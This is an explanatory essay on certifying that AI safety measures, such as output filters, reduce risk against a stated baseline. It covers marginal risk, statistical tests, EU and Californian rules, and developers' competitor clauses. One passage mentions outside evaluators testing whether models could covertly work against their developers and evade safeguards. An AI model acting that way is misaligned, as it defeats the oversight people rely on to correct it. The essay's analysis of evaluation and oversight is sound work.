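# Certifying that safety measures leave an AI system safer than its baseline

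## What a certificate of safety improvement claims

Companies try to reduce the harm an AI system does by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, limiting who may use the system, or having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. A certificate of safety improvement would be a formal statement, from a body independent of the company, that such a change left the system safer than it would otherwise have been. Similar certificates are common outside AI. American air-quality regulators have certified cuts in pollution since the 1970s, carbon registries have done something similar since the early 2000s, and English planning authorities have done it for wildlife habitat since 2024. For AI, the certificate is still mostly an idea, although European and Californian rules contain pieces of it.

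In an invented example, staff at a company that runs a public chat assistant count 400 harmful answers in March. On 1 April the company adds an output filter, a second program that screens each answer and blocks those it classifies as harmful, and the April count falls to 240. The company's safety lead, a hospital that wants to buy the assistant, or a regulator might then have to decide whether the filter made the deployment safer. The drop alone does not show that it did. Fewer people may have used the assistant in April, the company may have switched to a newer model in the same week it added the filter, or the staff may have had less time to count harmful answers.

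### The basic claim

The filter is a safety measure, which here means any change that someone makes to reduce harm from an AI system. To judge it, a reviewer needs a baseline, which is the system, situation or level of risk to compare the system under review with. The baseline that answers the question is the same assistant in April, with April's users and questions but no filter. This is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the safety measure, and nobody observed it. The March assistant is an easier baseline to use because its numbers are already on file, but its users and questions may have been different.

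The claim behind a certificate is then a subtraction:

**improvement = risk without the measure − risk with the measure**

Both terms have to cover the same period and the same use. Risk means expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of harmful event multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. Counts of harmful answers are a crude substitute for that sum, but they are enough to show how much depends on the first term.

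Suppose use was already falling, and April would have had 300 harmful answers without the filter. Then the filter accounts for only 60 of the drop, and the company's before-and-after figure overstates the filter's effect by 100. If instead a new trick for getting round the assistant's training spread in early April, and the unfiltered count would have reached 500, the filter prevented 260 harmful answers, more than the before-and-after figure shows. The filter could have worked well even if recorded harm had risen to 450, provided the count without it would have been 600. The company can observe the count with the filter but can only estimate the count without it, and most of the difficulty in certifying an improvement comes from that estimate.

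Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a system, while marginal risk is the difference in risk between a system and a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, draws this distinction and finds that leading AI companies increasingly assess marginal risk. The companies usually ask how much risk a new model adds. A safety improvement is marginal risk with the sign reversed, where the baseline is the same system without the safety measure.

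The same system can count as safer or riskier depending on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk in a world where nobody uses large language models (the type of AI behind chat assistants) and estimates how much their use adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to state espionage. Compared with a world without language models, the April assistant may well add risk, even though its filter makes it safer than it would be without one. The hospital therefore can't use a certificate that omits its baseline.

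Engineers in older industries have their own terms for a similar pair of quantities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard division between inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, and residual risk, the level after mitigation. For a fixed period and use, inherent risk minus residual risk is the improvement from all the mitigations together. A certificate for the filter alone requires comparing the risk with and without the filter while every other mitigation stays in place.

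### Why compare, and what a comparison leaves open

Some industries set an absolute limit instead of comparing against a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

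Limits like these are hard to check by observation alone. A run of *n* hours with no failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion failure-free hours. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by calculating from the known failure rates of parts, but a language model has no such parts, and there is little history of its worst possible harms. Williams and colleagues give this as the reason marginal risk is generally easier to measure. They note that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and that there is little evidence about them, but that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

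A simple model shows how that can be. Consider the harm that arises when people use the assistant to help plan an attack. In a given year it is roughly

**number of attempts × chance that the assistant gives real help × expected harm per helped attempt**

Nobody has good figures for the outer two factors, but the filter acts on the middle one, which testers can measure by sending the same dangerous requests with the filter on and off. If the assistant gives real help with 20 per cent of requests without the filter and 5 per cent with it, expected harm by this route falls by three quarters, whatever the other two factors are.

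The argument assumes that the filter doesn't change the outer factors, but it may, because someone who meets a refusal may rephrase the request twenty times or take it to another product. The result is also only a proportion. The testers can defend "75 per cent less" but can't put a figure on the harm avoided, because they don't know how much harm there would have been without the filter. For some risks, one common comparison is also unavailable. Phishing can be compared with a baseline world without language models, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concedes that there is no such baseline for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

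The larger limitation is that a system can become safer without becoming safe enough. A measure might cut the chance of a fatal accident from one in 100 a year to one in 1,000. A certificate could truthfully record that tenfold improvement, but the remaining risk would still be ten times the British nuclear limit. Conversely, a system that was nearly harmless to begin with may have almost no improvement to certify.

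Comparison can still serve as a test of acceptability, but only if people already accept the baseline. European transport regulators rely on this in a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Regulators of automated vehicles use a related principle, the positive risk balance. For example, a new railway signalling system that is as safe as the old one is tolerable because people already tolerated the old one's risk.

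That condition is doubtful for AI models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies' safety frameworks for comparing new models with earlier AI rather than with people working without AI, a practice that can gradually make intolerable risks look normal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that, with more models appearing every year, using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. Whether the growth would be exponential depends on how much extra risk each release is allowed, but the concern that total risk would grow seems right. Williams and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where no one expects a regulator to relax an airline's safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

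### From measurement to certificate

The words "measure", "verify", "audit" and "certify" refer to different things, though people often use them for the same piece of work. The filter example illustrates the differences.

Measuring means producing a number and saying how uncertain it is. The company's own testers can do this by sending the assistant the same 10,000 requests with the filter on and with it off, then reporting the two rates with their margins of error.

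Verification means checking a particular claim against evidence. If the company claims that its filter cuts harmful answers by 75 per cent, an outside laboratory can repeat the test and see whether the figure holds. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a recent British case in which NCC Group evaluated 72 security claims that FIOR, a security company, makes for a product that controls what AI agents may do. By FIOR's account, the published findings included no unmet claims and one area of doubt. These findings are useful to a buyer, but they don't establish that customers suffer fewer breaches with the product than they would without it, which FIOR did not describe NCC Group as testing.

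An audit examines the organisation as well as the claim. The auditor compares records, controls and conduct with a set of criteria, and checks who picked the 10,000 requests, whether the company ran the test six times and published the best result, and whether the filter tested in the laboratory is the one now in service. What a pass shows depends heavily on the criteria. California's new audit statute, whose text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A company could pass such an audit with a filter that achieves very little, if its legally required controls are in order.

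To certify a system, a recognised body puts its name and authority behind the claim that a stated version meets a stated requirement for a stated period, so that the hospital can act on the result without repeating the work. The body needs a requirement to certify against and the power to withdraw the certificate when the facts change. Good measurement can exist without a certificate, and older schemes have had trouble with certificates issued without good measurement.

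### Schemes that already certify improvements

In carbon crediting, a registry issues one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a project kept out of the air or removed from it. Each credit certifies that emissions were one tonne lower than they would have been without the project.

Biodiversity net gain, a rule of English planning law, requires many new developments to leave habitat worth at least 10 per cent more, on an official scoring system, than the site's habitat before building. When the planning authority approves the developer's plan, it certifies a planned gain over the original habitat. That baseline may differ from what the land would have become without development.

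In parts of the United States that fail federal air-quality standards, a company that wants to build or expand a large polluting plant must first secure emissions cuts, usually at other plants. These cuts are called air-pollution offsets, and the regulator certifies that they are real and go beyond what the law already required.

The carbon credit is the most similar to the claim about the filter, because both involve a difference between two quantities, the first of which can't be observed.

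### The position for general-purpose AI

As of December 2026, no authority in the European Union or the United States certifies that a safety measure made a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chat assistants) safer than it would have been without it. This statement does not cover China, South Korea, Singapore or the United Kingdom, which have their own rules or testing bodies.

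The closest rules to such a certificate are the EU's. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Providers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice (European Commission, 2025, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Under the code's safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), companies that sign up must test how well their safety mitigations work, including against people who try to defeat them. They may skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already through the process. The code therefore contains both a test of safety measures and a comparison with a baseline, but it does not combine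 them into a claim about what a measure changed. The company, rather than an authority, initially decides whether its model qualifies. Martino Lena (2026) makes the broader complaint that providers still partly set for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough.

California has gone furthest towards building a profession of outside AI auditors. Its 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is named after this arrangement. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, adds "independent verification organizations", auditors whom a state agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to choose them, and companies don't have to hire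 them. The agency must post a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. A completed audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case. A companion bill, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes a White House statement, they have since promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, a month before their 31 January 2027 deadline for having minimum standards for internal controls in place.

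OpenAI has acted on a related promise by signing agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it. Outsiders with deep access will therefore assess the safety measures, which is more than the public had before. The evaluators will publish their findings, but these will not be a certificate because no one has set a required improvement to certify against.

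The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that this is enough, because outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports her view and notes that Washington has not yet settled who licenses the auditors or who pays them.

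## Stating how much safer the system must be

A reviewer can't certify the assistant's filter until someone has written down how large an improvement is enough. The rule usually requires the system to be no worse than the baseline, better than it, or better by a required margin, which is the smallest improvement the rule accepts. English planning law sets a required margin of a 10 per cent gain in habitat. The positive risk balance for automated vehicles is closer to requiring only that the system be better. The choice among these requirements also determines what a company has to prove, and who benefits when it has done little testing.

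### What each form makes the company prove

Suppose the company replaces the model behind its assistant, and the hospital will accept the new version if it is no worse than the old one. Testers draw 100 dangerous requests at random for each version. The old version gives real help with 20 of them and the new version with 22. Chance could shift that difference by about 11 percentage points either way, so the new version might be anywhere from about 9 points better to 13 points worse. The company can truthfully say that it found no evidence of a decline. With 10,000 requests per version and the same percentages, the range would be about 1 to 3 points worse, which is evidence of a decline. A rule that accepts "no evidence that it is worse" therefore rewards the company for running the smaller test.

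The usual fix is to set a tolerance and require the company to show that any decline is smaller than that. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test on 100 requests fails because it can't rule out a 13-point decline. The test on 10,000 requests passes, even though it shows that the new version is slightly worse. The tolerance allows the new version to be worse by up to that amount, and the hospital should set it with that in mind.

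To meet the "better" standard, the company must rule out the possibility that the filter made no difference. Suppose testers send 1,000 random requests to the assistant without the filter and another 1,000 with it. The rate of real help falls from 20 to 14 per cent. The likely range for the fall is about 3 to 9 percentage points, which excludes zero, so the filter passes. With only 100 requests in each group, the same percentages would have given a range that included zero, and the filter would have failed.

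Suppose the rule requires a fall of at least 5 points. The best estimate, 6 points, meets this requirement, but the cautious end of the range, 3 points, does not. If the rule doesn't specify which figure to use, people will disagree about whether the filter passes. If the true fall is 6 points, the company would need roughly 11,000 requests per version to pass on the cautious figure.

Whether it is safe to require strict proof depends on what happens when the proof falls short. If the hospital rejects a new model for lack of evidence, it keeps the old one, but if it rejects a filter for the same reason, it keeps an assistant with no filter. Measures against rare catastrophes will have the least evidence, though some of these measures may be well worth having. It is sensible to let companies add safety measures before they can prove an improvement, but to certify the improvement only once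 they can.

### The railway version

European railways have long used the "no worse" form through the GAMAB principle, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). Because the comparison is overall, engineers may offset an increase in one risk with a decrease in another. New signalling that slightly raises the risk to track workers could pass if it reduces the risk of collisions by more.

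The EU's rail safety rules, in Implementing Regulation 402/2013, set out a more detailed procedure. A company making a significant change to the railway can show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable in three ways: by following recognised codes of practice, by estimating the risk explicitly, or by comparing the new system with a reference system. The reference system's safety level must have proved acceptable in use, and the system must still qualify for approval today in the country where the change will happen. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and run in similar conditions.

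If the new system matches the reference, the company may treat the hazards that the reference covers as acceptable and adopt the reference's safety requirements. Where the two systems differ, the company must show that the new one is still at least as safe, or add further measures. An independent assessment body checks the work.

The reference system must still be able to win approval today. An old signalling installation may lawfully stay in service for decades under the rules of its time, but engineers can't use it to justify building another like it.

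### Appendix 2 of the EU code

The safety chapter of the code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 has its own reference-system method, in Appendix 2. The method applies separately to each "systemic risk", the code's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Four of these are compulsory for every company that signs: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model can therefore qualify for one risk and not for another, and a company can't offset a rise in biological risk with a fall in cyber risk, which GAMAB's overall comparison would allow.

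The company first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the chapter's publication, or else it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter presumes this for a company's own models, and for any other model if the company has access to all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
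3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. After a search for possible harms, the company foresees no way of causing serious harm that differs materially from those of the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, give or take a negligible error, on relevant benchmarks, which here are standard tests that are quick to run. The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
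3. The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

A model that only equals its reference qualifies, so this is a "no worse" requirement despite the word "safer". Several of the conditions also depend on what the company knows or foresees, and a company that investigates less will know of fewer differences. The chapter counters this with a safety margin, which the company must make "sufficiently wide" where information about the reference is missing or the measurements contain errors. Ignorance ought therefore to make the status harder to obtain, and a recital on the precautionary principle supports this. But the appendix gives no figure for the margin or method for calculating one, and the company is the first to judge what is wide enough.

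For a qualifying model, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly update that its most capable models would otherwise need.

Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the clause's purpose in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) by imagining a company that trains a large model and two smaller related ones together. If the company can demonstrate that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, most of the effort goes into the largest. That seems a good use of scarce evaluators, but the company loses an outside check on the claim that qualified it for the relief. It must still justify the claim in its report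 to the AI Office, so the regulator can challenge it, though the public may never see the comparison.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete all the work it had skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. The chapter's general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies, so the company would have to act sooner if it found that the risks were unacceptable.

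### Two weak points in the appendix

Models that predate the chapter can serve as references without having gone through its full assessment. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, the chapter's chairs name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three meet the first condition by date alone. The other two conditions still apply, but a model meets the third if nobody has found reasonable grounds for concern, and nobody had to carry out the full assessment that might have found some.

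The gap will last for a while. According to a European Commission Q&A page, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. The exemption in Appendix 2 has no end date, although a bad result from a late assessment would be a reason to remove a model's reference status. The railway rule would require these models to have an acceptable record in use and to still qualify for approval now. A year or two without a known catastrophe is some evidence of safety, but too little to establish much about events that a regulator would want to happen less than once a century.

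The damage is limited because a much more capable new model would score above a 2025 reference and fail the benchmark condition. The exemption mainly helps new models that are no more capable than those of mid-2025. There may be many of these, and some may be cheap enough to reach very many people.

The benchmark condition has a different problem because it measures capability. In the Future of Life Institute edition, the benchmarks cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk in question. A new model that is more capable than its reference will therefore fail even if it is far better protected. That mistake is tolerable because it requires the company to do a full assessment but exposes nobody to extra risk.

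The opposite mistake, passing a model that is less safe than its reference, is more serious. A new model could score slightly lower than its reference but have much weaker training against dangerous requests. It would pass the benchmark condition, and only the third condition, about known differences, could stop it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies from a research group that tests AI models, warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to a model's capacity for real-world harm. The benchmark condition is a reasonable way to decide which models need a full assessment first, but it would be poor support for a certificate that used the word "safer".

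### Harm per use and total harm

A requirement also needs a unit. Suppose the chat assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and gives 4 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations, or 400 in total. The company adds the filter and the rate falls by 30 per cent, to 2.8 per 1,000. Over the same period use grows by 60 per cent, to 160,000 conversations. The monthly total is now 448, which is 12 per cent more than before:

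**0.70 × 1.60 = 1.12**

Both "30 per cent safer" and "12 per cent more harm" are correct, because the first refers to the rate of harm and the second to the total. If the rate falls by 30 per cent, total harm still rises whenever use grows by more than about 43 per cent.

Harm per conversation matters to a patient deciding whether to ask the assistant a question and to a hospital with a fixed number of patients, but a regulator responsible for a whole population has to care about total harm. The regulator also needs to know why use grew. If the assistant would have reached 160,000 conversations without the filter, it would have given 640 harmful answers, so the filter prevented 192. If the filter attracted the new customers, the total without it would have stayed at 400, so adding it led to 48 more. Even then, harm across the population could have fallen if the new customers had switched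 from a more dangerous product.

The EU chapter lists the numbers of business users and end-users among the factors that can create systemic risk. A company comparing a small, cheap model with a larger one from the same family should therefore count a bigger audience as a difference between them. Benchmark scores don't show this difference because they don't depend on how many people use the model.

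The choice of denominator matters even when total use is steady. If a redesigned AI agent splits a task into ten requests instead of one, harm per request falls by 90 per cent even though each task is as dangerous as before. Harm per completed task would be harder to manipulate. The company should have to keep using the unit named in the requirement for the life of the certificate.

### Severity and the people who bear the harm

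So far each harmful answer has counted the same, which is rarely right. Suppose 390 of the 400 harmful answers were minor, such as insults, and 10 were serious, such as dangerous medical advice. After the company adds a filter, with use unchanged, the minor ones fall to 230 but the serious ones rise to 14, perhaps because the company relaxed another safeguard to make room for the filter. The total number of harmful answers has fallen by 39 per cent. The weighted harm has fallen by about 24 per cent if a serious answer counts as much as 10 minor ones, but it has risen by about 4 per cent if a serious answer counts as much as 50. At a weight of 40, the weighted harm is the same as before.

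The weights are a judgement about how bad the harms are, so testing can't determine them. The company should at least not choose them after seeing the results. Whoever writes the requirement can fix the weights in advance, or avoid them by setting a separate requirement for each level of severity. Separate requirements are easier to defend when people disagree strongly about the weights, but they rule out some trade-offs that most people would accept.

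The EU chapter doesn't require companies to be this precise. They must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the result as a score such as "moderate" or "critical". Such a score can be enough to decide whether to add a safeguard, but it isn't enough for a required margin, because nobody can say whether a move from "critical" to "moderate" is a 30 per cent improvement.

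An average can also hide who bears the harm. Suppose 95 per cent of the assistant's conversations are in English and the filter's developers trained it mostly on English text. With the filter, the harmful rate falls from 4 to 2.6 per 1,000 in English but rises from 4 to 6.6 in the other languages. The overall rate is 2.8, the same 30 per cent improvement as before, although one group now faces 65 per cent more harm. Some of those at risk may not use the assistant, such as the targets of a phishing message that someone else wrote with its help. A requirement can name the groups that matter and limit how much worse any of them may fare. Each group then needs enough test cases, which makes testing more expensive and in practice keeps the list short.

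### Absolute figures and an absolute ceiling

A percentage reduction doesn't show how much risk remains. Suppose a rule requires every company to halve its rate of harmful answers. One company goes from 40 to 20 per 1,000 conversations and passes. Another goes from 2 to 1.2 and fails, although the first company's rate is still nearly 17 times as high. Percentage rules favor companies that start with high rates, and they give companies some reason not to improve before the baseline period.

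Giving both levels, "from 4 to 2.8 per 1,000 conversations", avoids most of this. If the hospital expects 5,000 conversations a month and its patients ask similar questions, it can also work out that it should expect about 14 harmful answers instead of 20. For the worst harms, nobody knows the absolute level, but the certificate can still give absolute figures for the step that testers measured, such as the share of dangerous requests that get real help, and leave out any estimate of deaths avoided.

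Absolute reporting still doesn't limit total harm. If the rate of harm fell by 30 per cent and use grew by 60 per cent every year, the company could earn a certificate each year while total harm nearly doubled in six years. An absolute ceiling on risk, which the system may not exceed whatever the comparison shows, would prevent that. METR's example of an overall tolerance is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

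A ceiling has to specify whether it applies to each product or to all of them together. The chapter's chairs expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties. If ten companies each had a model exactly at a 10 per cent limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 65 per cent. A ceiling for each product may therefore allow a total risk quite different from what the public would accept. Dividing a shared ceiling among competitors is a political problem that a testing laboratory cannot solve.

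Uncertain estimates also make a risk ceiling hard to apply. As an example of an estimate the EU code allows, Campos gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. A rule with a 5 per cent ceiling must specify which end of that range counts before the estimate can pass or fail. Campos also doubts that companies will publish such numbers, because they look so bad. The EU chapter leaves each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so there is no common ceiling to compare the numbers with.

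A ceiling on risk can also block an improvement. If the current system has twice the permitted risk and its replacement would be slightly over the limit, a strict ceiling keeps the worse system in use unless the regulator can shut it down too. This is a good reason to separate certification from permission. The certificate can record that the replacement is safer, and the regulator can still refuse permission or grant it for a limited time.

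For the chat assistant, a usable requirement might be that the filter must reduce harmful answers by at least 1 per 1,000 conversations compared with the same version without the filter, even at the cautious end of the estimated range. It might also limit how much the rate can rise in any major language, and cap seriously harmful answers at 20 a month however much use grows. A company could then know before testing what would count as failure.

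## Choosing the baseline

The requirement for the chat assistant's filter used the same version of the assistant without the filter as its baseline. That suits a claim about the filter, but a hospital choosing between products, or a regulator worried about weapons, may need another comparison. Williams and colleagues list baselines including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A product can look safer than some of these baselines and riskier than others.

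### One model, five verdicts

Suppose the company is about to release a new model with a filter. Testers recruit volunteers with no specialist training and ask them to complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Each group gets a different kind of help, and the groups are large enough that the testers can ignore chance differences between them. The figures are invented.

| Help available to the volunteers | Share who complete the task | New model with its filter, by comparison |
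|---|---|---|
| New model with its filter | 12% | – |
| New model without its filter | 30% | 18 points safer |
| Company's previous model, with its safeguards | 9% | 3 points riskier |
| Competitor's model | 16% | 4 points safer |
| Human adviser with orders to refuse dangerous requests | 10% | 2 points riskier |
| Search engine and textbooks, no modern AI | 4% | 8 points riskier |

All five verdicts are true. A certificate is justified if it makes a claim only about the filter. But the company is also replacing a safer model with a riskier one, and volunteers who use the new model succeed three times as often as those without AI. If a company is allowed to pick its baseline after seeing this table, it will pick the first or third comparison.

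### What each baseline needs, and how a company could game it

Comparing the new model with and without its filter shows what the filter did. Testers can switch a filter off, but if the safety measure is a training method, they need a copy of the model that the company saved before that training. Outsiders can rarely get the unprotected version without the company's help. The company can also make that version worse than anything it would have released. If engineers skip the usual training against dangerous requests because they expect the filter to catch them, the unfiltered figure might be 30 per cent instead of 15, and part of the improvement credited to the filter would only make up for the skipped training.

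The previous model is the right baseline for a customer deciding whether to accept an upgrade. The British AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers need to run both models on the same tasks and put the same effort into breaking each one's safeguards. Old results are a poor substitute for retesting the old model, because attackers have usually found better tricks since. A company could make the new model look safer by attacking both models with a year's worth of tricks known to work on the old one, before anyone has had time to adapt them to the new one. It could also compare the new model with the old one as it stood at launch, ignoring safeguards added later.

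Human performance matters when the AI system would take over work that people do now. Data on it are often worse than one would expect, since few organisations have measured how well their staff perform. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the right answers. The answers may be unknown because outcomes arrive late, checking them costs too much, or people have long assumed that the old process was safe.

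*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares two ways of evaluating contract bids when the correct decisions aren't known. One pairs an AI system with a human evaluator, and the other uses two human evaluators. Across 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 per cent lower with the AI, and the researchers concluded that the new arrangement was no worse and slightly better. But a difference this small on 200 cases can't rule out that the new arrangement is modestly worse. The inconsistency rate also doesn't count cases where both evaluators make the same wrong decision.

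Evaluators can easily lower a human baseline by choosing people who are untrained, hurried or badly paid. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers who compare AI models with people need to measure human performance more rigorously and report their methods more openly. An assistant that is as safe as people on each task can still cause more total harm, because a popular assistant talks to far more people than any human adviser does. Regulators of automated vehicles also use a human baseline, but they have much better records of human drivers than evaluators of AI assistants have of human advisers.

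Comparing an AI system with a world without modern AI shows how much risk AI has added in total. For misuse, testers can approximate this baseline with a control group that has only a search engine and textbooks, but this is getting harder now that search engines contain AI and many volunteers have already learned from it. A company that wants a small difference between the control group and the group using AI can give the control group unusually good textbooks, extra time or better-qualified members. Each of these raises the control group's 4 per cent success rate.

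Using a competitor's model as the baseline shows whether the new model gives attackers anything they can't already get. Anyone can send requests to a public product, but only the competitor knows all of its safeguards. The simplest way to game the comparison is to choose the competitor with the most dangerous model. Unlike the other baselines, this one can become less safe without the company doing anything. Several companies have written this baseline into their safety policies.

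### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline excludes it, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The name "pre-AI" is slightly imprecise because capable chat assistants existed in 2023, but later releases can't change a baseline with a fixed date. In the table, the volunteers with textbooks represent a pre-AI baseline, and the competitor's model represents a post-AI baseline, provided no more dangerous model is available.

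Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. Amazon, in a policy quoted by Williams and colleagues, asks whether a model could give attackers material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". The model in the table adds 8 points if "existing tools" means only search engines, but nothing if the term also includes the competitor's model. The same test results could therefore put the model above or below Amazon's threshold.

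*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies further gaps in the definition. A baseline with current AI might include the company's own released models or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, each release makes the next one look less harmful. It is also unclear whether a company may count models that it expects competitors to release. If it may, every company can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, even if none has released anything dangerous yet.

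Because small increases in risk can add up under a post-AI baseline, Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take almost no effort, but preparing to reduce the combined risk is much harder, because no single developer controls it and hardly any developers have said how much risk would be too much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would tolerate.

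A company can report both baselines. In the example, it could say that volunteers succeed 4 per cent of the time without modern AI, 16 per cent with the most dangerous model on the market and 12 per cent with its own. A regulator needs the no-AI baseline to decide whether the present level of risk is tolerable, and the market baseline to estimate what blocking the release would achieve. If the company published only the comparison with the market, it would leave out the rise from 4 to 12 per cent, which is the larger part of the risk.

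### Developers' clauses on competitors' safeguards

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle the most severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors' models, some explicitly and some implicitly.

Anthropic and OpenAI had the most explicit clauses. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. This policy was considerably looser than Anthropic's first, from 2023, which allowed such a step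 only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information that supports this claim. These conditions make the clause narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

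Google DeepMind's September 2025 clause lets the company adjust its security against model theft if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Microsoft's and Amazon's policies do not explicitly permit this. Both policies assess a new model by what it adds to existing tools, and Microsoft's expressly counts models that anyone can download among those tools.

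A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies release models that are each enough for the same attack, neither model reaches the threshold, because withdrawing one would leave the other available. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law, where a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts hold all the owners liable. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies its test in practice.

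### The developers' case

The argument for these clauses has some merit. Safeguards take money and time, and they sometimes block legitimate users. If everyone who wants dangerous help can get the same help elsewhere, one company's safeguards have these drawbacks without preventing much harm. OpenAI makes this point in its clause, describing weak safeguards elsewhere as a limit on how far its own can reduce risk. Biosecurity researchers occasionally argue, similarly, that when several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little danger. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight that the leading AI companies do not have.

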